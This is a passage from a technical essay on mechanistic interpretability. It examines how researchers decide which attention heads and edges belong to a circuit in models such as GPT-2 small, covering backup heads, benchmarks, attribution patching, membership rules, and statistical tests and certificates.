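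These percentages apply to idealised affine connections. For the idealised normalisation steps in the paper, only polynomials of degree five or higher can escape, and for simple softmax and gated connections none can. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches never left a cubic completely undetermined. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection had a mean square more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single patching. Kadu and colleagues planned this analysis after inspecting the data.

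Their remedy is to measure the interaction directly. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the logit difference when the experimenter sets A's output to *u* and B's to *v*, and let 0 stand for a head's normal output. The four-point contrast is

*T*(*u*, *v*) = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

It is zero when B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. Removing *a* and *b* in the toy network gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and removing *a* and *c* gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Apart from the sign, this is the interaction *I* from the joint removals. Ordinary patching of A does not give *Y*(*u*, 0), because B responds to the change. The experimenter has to hold B at its normal output, as Gong and colleagues did when they froze the backup heads.

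Kadu and colleagues applied the contrast to four S-inhibition heads and three name movers in GPT-2 small. In 31 usable runs, each with 256 joint settings, changing an S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. Each run's figure is a root mean square, so individual settings could differ more, and the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%. A cubic model fitted to single patches predicted the contrasts far worse than assuming they were zero.

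Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication with 24 new prompts from eight templates. The contrast was below both size limits in all eight templates, though they had chosen the limits after seeing the first results. A comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of those heads' contrasts were too small to distinguish from numerical error by the registered standard. The registered rule required every part to succeed, so they regard the whole result as exploratory.

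The experiment shows only that the two outputs have nearly additive effects on the answer once both are set. S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and the experiment bypassed this route by fixing the name mover's output. The result is therefore not evidence that heads in this circuit are generally independent. The name movers and their backups clearly are not, since removing all 11 did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects combined, and additive effects would have made the two equal.

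### Redundant parts in theories of constitution

The theories of constitution mostly disagree about redundant parts because they make different assumptions about what the experimenter may change at the same time.

| Theory | Two parts that both work, like kidneys | A backup that is silent until damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual manipulability (2007) | Undetermined | Irrelevant |
| Matched interlevel experiments (2021) | Experiments give no verdict | Experiments give no verdict |
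| Causal betweenness | Both belong | Does not belong in runs where it stays silent |
| Krickel's causal account | A part is excluded if the other fully compensates | Excluded |
| Regularity theory | Both belong | Belongs if the data include runs in which it is on |
| No de-coupling | Both belong, perhaps in different minimal sets | Belongs only if damaged runs count |

The entry for betweenness follows from a remark by Craver and colleagues that betweenness holds primarily between particular events. If a backup does nothing in a given run, it has no activity in that run that could lie between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues also suggest that INUS conditions, the basis of the regularity theory, may help with redundancy, but they do not work out how to combine the two approaches.

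Baumgartner and Casini think the test they took from Woodward also handles redundancy easily. The test blocks one route while the input changes. It works for the toy network, but the result depends on the value at which the experimenter holds the blocked unit. Suppose *d* stays on throughout. If *b* is held at 0, turning the input on changes the output through *a*. If *b* is held at 1, the output is already 1, so *a* makes no difference. Krickel's account excludes a compensated kidney for the same reason.

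When two parts both work in normal runs, it is better to test each one with the other held inactive, because this shows what each does on its own. If one part is a backup that is silent in normal runs, holding the other inactive creates the damage that the backup responds to, so the experiment tests a different phenomenon. A researcher should therefore check what a backup contributes in undamaged runs before including it in the circuit. The eight backup heads pass this check as a group on the task with Mary and John, but their combined contribution of 0.57 does not show that each head would pass it alone.

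## Networks whose circuit is known or can be searched exhaustively

In an ordinary trained network, a researcher can check a membership test only against other tests. If a new method leaves out a head that Wang, Variengien and colleagues put in their circuit for GPT-2 small, either the method or the published circuit could be wrong. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) resampled GPT-2 small's components one at a time. Resampling some heads outside the circuit changed the answer more often than resampling some heads inside it. Resampling the first MLP, which the circuit omits, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

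To get an independent standard, researchers have built networks around a circuit they chose beforehand, and have studied networks small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

### Compiled networks

Tracr takes a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do. It translates the program into the weights of a transformer without training, so the user knows which components carry out each step.

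Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used two Tracr networks to test search methods, including their own, ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the output, one edge at a time, replacing the signal along each edge with the signal from a corrupted input. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. A higher threshold deletes more edges. To score the method, Conmy and colleagues plotted the share of true edges it kept against the share of false edges it kept, across all thresholds. The area under this curve is 1 for a method that always ranks true edges above false ones, and about 0.5 for guessing.

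ACDC scored poorly on both networks when signals were replaced with those from other inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when signals were replaced with zeros. Miller and colleagues traced such low scores to a ground-truth circuit that included a standing condition.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Most weights in a Tracr network are zero, unlike those in a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs and the other one from a simplified account of the task with Mary and John.

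They first assigned each step of the algorithm to particular heads or MLPs in the new network. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

- Copying an assigned component's activity from another input has a different effect from changing the corresponding step of the algorithm.
- Copying an unassigned component's activity from another input changes the answer.
- The unaltered network gives a wrong answer.

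The second penalty was their addition to an existing method. Without it, unassigned components often did part of the work.

They then ablated single components in the 16 main networks and in the one for Mary and John. The table gives the share of answers that changed in three of these networks.

| Task | Ablation | Components in the circuit | Components outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting spam | Resample | 100% | 0% |
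| | Mean | 22% | 0% |
| | Zero | 0% | 0–10% |
| Comparing opening and closing brackets | Resample | 71–99% | 0% |
| | Mean | 61–76% | 0% |
| | Zero | 82–98% | 0–100% |
| Repeating the input | Resample | 0–100% | 0–1% |
| | Mean | 0–79% | 0–1% |
| | Zero | 35% | 0% |

Zero ablation would miss the entire spam circuit. In the bracket network, it would rank at least one component outside the circuit above every component in it. Resampling separates members from non-members much better, but it misses a member of the circuit that repeats the input.

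This result seems to favour resampling, but it can't settle which method handles standing conditions correctly, because the benchmark also used resampling to create its answer key. During training, the second penalty tests unassigned components only by swapping their activity between inputs, and a swap cannot reveal a component whose output is constant. Unassigned components could therefore supply constants that the network needs, as unit *k* does in the toy network. Gupta and colleagues concede that the effects under zero ablation may mean their circuits are "not entirely true", though they add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

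The true circuits do not always pass a test of faithfulness either. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated every non-member at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. On a task that asks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", accuracy was 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the right one, and 84% when they had to be within 0.25. Ablating many components together may push the network into states that did not occur in training. The training also swapped only one non-member at a time, which leaves room for backup components. For 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the non-members together to discourage such backups.

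They also compared five search methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC did significantly better than three of them. If one picks a network at random for each method, ACDC has about a 91% chance of outscoring edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients. ACDC's advantage over a refined version that averages gradients along a path was not significant. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, perhaps because of the strict training, so edge attribution patching may not do as poorly on ordinary models.

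InterpBench's networks resemble ordinary ones in some ways. On a measure that is 0 for identical distributions, the distribution of weights in an MLP on one task differed from that of a normally trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for Tracr. But each network runs a single small algorithm, and the members of its circuit are much easier to detect. In the network trained on the simplified account of Mary and John, resampling a member changed between 48% and 100% of answers. In GPT-2 small, resampling a head in the published circuit changed 2.8% of answers on average, and resampling one outside it changed 0.9%. A method that fails on InterpBench is probably unsound, but one that succeeds may still fail on networks where many components contribute to the same behavior.

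### Trying every circuit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests identify only one explanation. They trained tiny perceptrons on logic gates. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

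They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in these circuits. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler gates, such as

(A ∨ B) ∧ ¬(A ∧ B)  or  (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B)

An interpretation assigns a gate to each neuron. It passes if every neuron's activity separates the cases where its gate gives 0 from the cases where it gives 1, and the gates fit together from layer to layer. The 85 circuits averaged 536 passing interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

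Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They used the interventions that causal abstraction requires. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers, with only three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits.

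These totals exaggerate the uncertainty about membership. Most of the 45,500 explanations disagree about what a neuron computes, and two researchers can disagree about that while agreeing that the neuron belongs to the circuit. Many working circuits may also differ only in the unnecessary components they include. In the toy network, where *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*), 12 sets of units give the right output on their own. All contain *u*, *k* and *d*, together with *a*, *b* or both, with or without the useless units *c* and *e*. Only two of the 12 are minimal. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring sparse circuits would solve the problem, since it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. In the toy network, it still leaves two circuits.

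### Different circuits in one language model

Nobody can try every circuit in GPT-2 small, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched it for circuits that differ as much as possible in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit for the task with Mary and John, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both chose the right name 100% of the time when every other edge was set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges used by either circuit. Twenty such searches produced circuits that together used 7,382 edges, but only 11 of these edges appeared in all twenty circuits.

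Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid realisations of the task, and that all of them are active in normal operation. The first claim is better supported than the second. Deleting either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance, even though over 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the two circuits were independent routes to the answer, like *a* and *b* in the toy network, the other should have kept working. This result was partly by design, because the search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the task, but it still means that either the circuits depend on their few shared edges or the remaining network interferes with them.

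Their smallest circuit gives another reason for caution, because it probably gets the answer by a working method that the intact network doesn't use. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. By itself it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names. Nothing in the circuit controls where the head attends, so the head presumably attends equally everywhere and lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice.

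In the full network, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The edges form a chain, so removing one already breaks it. The drop in accuracy after removing a second edge must therefore come from other routes that include these edges.

Some of the variation comes from arbitrary choices in the search. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer, the resulting circuits shared 174 of their combined 608 edges.

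### When different circuits do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether structurally different circuits also work differently. When a five-word sequence appeared again, five Pythia models had to copy the word that had followed it the first time. This rule was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Three ACDC runs for each model and condition gave 75 circuits.

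In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 36.6% of their combined edges on average. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so changing the words altered the circuit little more than repeating the search did. Adding the edges that appeared for only one band to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so those edges were not specialised for their band.

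The analysis can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. They either copied from the prompt or answered from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and answering from the table relied on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

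The results also depended on which connections the researchers kept when they ran a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest than with those edges alone. A list of heads can therefore look faithful because of connections that the search excluded.

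They distinguish three reasons why circuits vary: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs are sufficient, or the model really has several independent pathways. Their evidence supports the first two, and they regard the third as possible but unproven. That seems the right reading of Chen and colleagues' results too. Their study covers two tasks, the second of which is subject–verb agreement, and one family of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. These models are much closer to those used in practice than an XOR network is, but still far smaller than today's largest models.

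### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If many circuits implement one algorithm, it might be easier to determine whether two networks share an algorithm than to identify that algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, the method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then checks whether a network's internal states are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score, congruity, is 1 if each is closer equally often and 0 if the network's own variants are always closer.

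The paper first tested congruity on six hand-coded algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, with 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms that sort the numbers averaged 0.43 with one another, but 0.01 with the two that count them. On the task with Mary and John, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

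Researchers can't use congruity to decide which components belong to a circuit, because they must already know which components lie outside it to make the variants. If they mistake a member of the circuit for an outside component, altering it may change the algorithm the variants are supposed to share.

### What belongs when several circuits pass

There are several ways to define membership when more than one circuit passes the tests. The toy network shows what each would include.

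| Rule | Units that belong |
|---|---|
| Membership is relative to a chosen minimal circuit | *u*, *k*, *d* and either *a* or *b* |
| In every passing circuit | *u*, *k*, *d* |
| In most circuits from repeated searches | *u*, *k*, *d* and whichever of *a* and *b* the searches kept more often |
| In at least one passing circuit | All seven |
| In at least one minimal passing circuit | *u*, *k*, *d*, *a*, *b* |

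Chen and colleagues' position implies the first rule. They object that Tracr, InterpBench and the MIB benchmark assume a single right answer. The objection is fair for scores that reward only the smallest circuit, but a network with one wiring diagram can contain many sufficient circuits, as the toy network does. Someone who knows the diagram can say that *a* and *b* both contribute without choosing between the circuits.

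Taking the intersection leaves out both *a* and *b*, so the remaining circuit doesn't work. The same happened in the Pythia models, where the edges common to all five conditions kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that most of them find. *The Parliament in the Model* proposes a similar consensus across different methods, examples and thresholds. A majority vote is a sensible way to remove noise, but it defines membership poorly because it would include only one of *a* and *b*, for no reason to do with the network, and might include none of three interchangeable units.

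The last rule is essentially that of the regularity theory, and it gives the right result here. But in the six-unit network of Hadad and colleagues, it also counts as part of the circuit units that produce the output only after other units have been removed.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several solutions without committing to one. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. For those who want uniqueness, they suggest requiring a causal justification for every component left out, or testing explanations against several criteria at once. They also warn that some explanations may never be distinguishable by evidence, much as two formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions.

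Stronger tests look more promising than a rule for combining circuits as a way to decide which components belong to a circuit. Membership depends on what components do when the rest of the network is present, and running a circuit by itself shows only what they could do. A researcher who finds two sufficient circuits can treat them like *a* and *b* in the joint removals, by recording both during normal runs and then blocking them separately and together. This would not determine which logic gate a neuron computes, but a neuron can belong to a circuit even if no one knows which gate it computes.

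## Scores, thresholds and statistical tests for a circuit's boundary

Craver's criterion depends only on whether changing a part makes a difference to the behaviour, whereas ablation and patching measure how large the difference is. Almost every head in a transformer makes some difference, so researchers ignore effects below a certain size. This cut-off determines which borderline components belong to the circuit, and the criterion does not specify what it should be.

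### Cutting a circuit out of a list of scores

ACDC, the search method of Conmy and colleagues, deletes an edge if doing so adds less than a threshold to the difference between the circuit's predictions and the whole network's. The threshold limits how much each deletion can add but not the total, so a thousand deletions that each fall slightly below it could together increase the difference by almost 1,000 times the threshold.

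ACDC also has to run the network at least once for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Suppose a patch changes a component's output from *a* to *a* + *δ*, and *M* measures the behaviour. The true effect and the estimate are

Δ = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)

Δ̂ = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ*

The gradient ∇*M*(*a*) is the rate at which *M* changes as the output starts to move away from *a*, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every component. The estimate is exact if *M* changes at a constant rate between the two values, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. If *M*(*a*) = *a*² and the patch moves *a* from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. The integrated-gradient version averages the gradient over several points between the two values. Here the gradient is 2*a*, which averages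 1 over the whole path, so the method gives the right answer.

Once every edge has a score, a researcher can keep the edges above a threshold or the top *n*. The researcher also has to choose whether to rank edges by signed score or by absolute value. Ranking by signed score puts edges that work against the right answer at the bottom, while ranking by absolute value puts the strongest of them near the top. This choice can determine whether the circuit includes the negative name mover heads.

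Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where the errors of attribution patching come from. The error is

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + a smaller remainder

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*. They found that the main term comes mostly from how later parts of the network respond to the patch, not from curvature at the patched component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Earlier corrections had used only the local curvature.

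Zhang and Wang compute the main term directly, with one more backward pass. On the task with Mary and John, this correction reduced the average error for the five most important components of GPT-2 small from 18.1% to 12.0%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.0%. In Pythia-410M, where the patches were unusually large, the one-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

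They also divide the size of the main term by the size of the estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that bad. Such errors can change which heads a circuit includes. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which belongs to the published circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a circuit of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would leave it out. The correction moves it up to 12th but doesn't justify setting the cutoff at 20 heads.

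### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed two tests that compare sets of components instead of ranking components individually. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the whole network and *C* the circuit, and let "\" mean "with these components removed".

- **Completeness:** for every subset *K* of *C*, the gap |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in *C*, there is some subset *K* of the other members for which |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

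A complete circuit responds to damage as the network does. A minimal circuit has no member that is useless in every situation.

The completeness and minimality tests correctly include backup components. In the toy network, where *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*), suppose the input is 1 and removing a unit means setting that unit to 0. The circuit {*u*, *k*, *d*, *a*} gives the right output but is incomplete, because removing *a* reduces the circuit's output to 0 while the full network still produces output through *b*. Adding *b* makes the circuit complete. Both *a* and *b* pass the minimality test, because removing either one changes the output once the other is gone. The idle unit *c* fails it, so only {*u*, *k*, *d*, *a*, *b*} passes both tests.

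The two tests work less well when components cancel each other out. In the six-unit network of Hadad and colleagues, the circuits {*v*₁} and {*v*₁, …, *v*₅} each pass both tests. The completeness test removes only members of the proposed circuit, so testing {*v*₁} leaves the cancelling pairs intact.

Applying the tests in full is also impractical because a circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues could check only some of them. A researcher still has to decide which gaps count as small or large.

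### Scoring a method at many sizes

The *MIB* benchmark avoids choosing a cut-off by evaluating search methods instead of individual circuits. It defines faithfulness as

*f*(*C*) = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* the whole network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the network scores 1. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If *k* is the share of edges kept, the benchmark's two scores are

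CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, and the best possible integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. Random circuits in GPT-2 small have a CMD of 0.75, the score a method would get if its circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they included the whole network.

The table shows results on the task with Mary and John. The last column gives the area under the curve for distinguishing true edges from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its results come from a different network, which the benchmark's creators trained to contain a known circuit.

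| Method | CMD in GPT-2 small | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Averaged over all tasks and models, integrated gradients on the input did best by both scores, though several other methods came close. Circuits made of whole nodes did much worse than those made of edges, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

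Exact patching had the lowest CMD in the table but was worse than guessing at finding the known circuit. *MIB* suggests that exact patching's results may be uneven because it was run on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge separately. The two columns describe different networks, so they do not contradict each other. Even so, a low CMD is weak evidence that a method has found the right edges.

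Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best later methods reduced CMD in GPT-2 small only from 0.03 to 0.02, but raised CPR from 1.85 (integrated gradients on the input) to 2.43 (an average of four methods). At a CPR of 2.43, the circuits prefer the right name more than twice as strongly as the whole network does. They can do this by leaving out components that oppose the right answer.

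*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which describes one of the entries, therefore used a different selection rule for each score. For CMD, it kept a fixed proportion of edges with positive scores and chose the rest by the absolute size of their scores. For CPR, it kept edges whose scores stayed positive when it resampled the data. The benchmark's creators consider it legitimate either to look for what promotes a behaviour, which CPR measures, or to explain the whole algorithm, which CMD measures. CMD is the better guide to membership, because a head that lowers the score of "Mary" still helps determine how strongly the network favours that name.

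In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object that both scores weight all circuit sizes equally. Circuits with less than a tenth of the edges contribute only about a tenth of the score, although researchers want small circuits. Their alternative gives small circuits more weight. They also measure how much performance the network loses on the task when they patch the circuit, and subtract the average loss on other tasks.

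Their search method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads have the largest effect when patched together. It can hold some later heads at their normal values so that they cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With some later heads held fixed, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, which reversed the ranking. On the benchmark's public test set, JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of another 2026 method, MAttr, on CMD and on both measures of removal.

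Scoring circuits at many sizes is a fair way to compare methods, but a researcher still has to pick one size to decide whether a particular attention head belongs.

### Does relevance come in degrees?

One response is that membership is all or nothing, and that scores measure only how important each member is. Craver and Kaplan's *Are More Details Better?* (2020) fits this view. It argues that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast the explanation addresses, such as why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" rather than "John". This is a good reason to omit irrelevant components, but it does not tell a researcher which slightly relevant ones to omit.

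Another response is that relevance itself comes in degrees, so a head with a large effect belongs to the mechanism more fully than one with a small effect. A defender of this view needs a way to measure degrees of relevance, and reasonable measures give different results.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined a component's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that component. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is the contribution a component makes when it is added to those already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the components.

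We can compare them on the toy network by fixing *k* at 1 and treating *d*, *a*, *b* and *c* as the contributors to an output of 1. With nothing removed, the output depends on *d*, but it depends on *a* only after *b* is removed. For the Shapley value, *c* makes no difference, so only the six orders of *d*, *a* and *b* matter. Unit *d* completes a working set in four of them, and *a* and *b* in one each.

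| Unit | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 1 | 2/3 |
| *a* | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| *b* | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.2 keeps *a* and *b* under the first measure but drops them under the second, leaving a circuit that does not work.

More redundancy makes this worse. If *n* interchangeable units did the job of *a* and *b*, each would have a responsibility of 1/*n* and a Shapley value of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)). With eight such units, the values are 1/8 and 1/72. A cut-off of 0.2 on either measure would exclude all eight, even though removing all eight stops the output. Any fixed cut-off above zero excludes a large enough group of interchangeable units.

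All the measures assign *c* a contribution of zero and the other three a nonzero contribution. This favours treating membership as all or nothing and importance as a separate question. In a real transformer, however, very few components contribute exactly nothing, so the circuits researchers draw are better understood as the most important part of a mechanism than as the whole of it.

### Testing a circuit against chance

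Statistics can at least show whether an effect is distinguishable from noise. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the whole network outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's performance is statistically independent of the original network's.
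- **Minimality:** no edge is unnecessary.

To test minimality, they needed to know how much removing an irrelevant edge typically matters. They added random paths to the circuit, assuming these were irrelevant, and measured the effect of removing one of their edges. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if the data show that removing it does not have a larger effect than at least 90% of these random removals.

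Two circuits compiled by Tracr passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small transformer passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small failed all three, as did one for choosing a later year. Removing about 20% of the edges from the Mary and John circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit had little effect on faithfulness.

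Removing any of the four trained circuits still did significantly more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a circuit passes whenever the data fail to show a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real difference.

A circuit may also depend on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from each original one by sampling with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the edges found in either. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 80%.

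Some of this variation is real, since the exact effect of an edge in GPT-2 small typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Attribution patching, which approximates this effect, added more variation, and the result was often larger than the average. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 80%. They also note that their measure treats all edges alike, so a circuit with low overlap may still have a stable core.

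*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of tests. Circuit searches can likewise return plausible results for networks with random weights. The paper recommends running the same search on randomised copies of the network and checking that the trained network stands out. Twenty copies are enough to reach a *p*-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21.

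This guards against finding mechanisms where none exist. It does not help when several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, because more precise measurements leave them tied. In such cases, the paper recommends using more varied interventions and, if the tie remains, reporting all the surviving explanations.

### Certificates

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn stability into a guarantee. They randomly delete examples from the dataset, run a search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in the circuit if the search includes it in more than a share *τ* of runs, and out if the search excludes it in more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains. With 99.9% confidence, a decision of "in" or "out" then stays the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

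*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*⌋

and *p* is the probability of deleting each example. With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, their default for image models, *r* is 1. On the task with Mary and John, the certified circuit had 58% fewer edges than the ordinary one and was also 100% accurate.

Abstaining is a sensible way to handle borderline components, much as Craver's criterion leaves mixed cases undetermined, but Anani and colleagues then leave these components out of the final circuit. If small changes in the data determined whether a search kept *a* or *b* in the toy network, the method would abstain on both, and with both left out the circuit would not work. The guarantee also covers only the search's consistency, not its correctness, so a search that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would get a perfect certificate.

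*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) certifies a circuit's score, not which components belong to the circuit. The method computes a confidence interval for the average effect of an intervention, and this interval remains valid however often the researcher checks it and whenever they stop. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee if the researcher keeps testing until the result looks good.

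Asiaee applied this to circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, copying the heads' activity from a clean run into a corrupted one. The score was the share of the clean logit difference that the copying restored.

| Heads in the circuit | Estimated recovery | Prompt pairs needed to certify at least 90% | Prompt pairs needed to certify at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | 118 | 1,545 |
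| 9 | 97.0% | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 97.1% | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 102 | 357 |

All five circuits pass at both levels. The estimates are reliable, but they do not determine whether the other ten heads in the largest circuit belong. Requiring 96% would favour larger circuits, since after 2,000 pairs the interval for 13 heads stayed above 96% and the interval for seven heads did not. Nothing about the network makes 96% the right standard. Asiaee acknowledges that the method does not guarantee that the chosen score captures the mechanism.

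Each of these methods leaves some such choice to the researcher.

| Work | What it checks or guarantees | What the researcher still chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Whether a circuit or edge differs from random ones | The random comparison and the percentile to beat |
| Méloux and colleagues | How much the circuit changes with the data and method | How much overlap is enough |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Whether randomised networks give similar results | What to randomise |
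| Anani and colleagues | That decisions survive a few changes to the dataset | How many edges the search keeps, and *τ* |
| Hadad and colleagues | That the circuit's output stays close to the network's over a range of inputs | The range and the tolerance |
| Asiaee | That the true average score lies in an interval | The interventions and the required score |

Of these choices, the comparison with random edges has the clearest justification, because it gives a lower limit on the effects worth counting. Above that limit, the right cut-off depends on what the circuit is for. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour needs to include the backup components, while someone who wants a readable diagram may leave out many small contributors. If researchers publish every component's score along with the circuit, readers with other purposes can choose a different cut-off.
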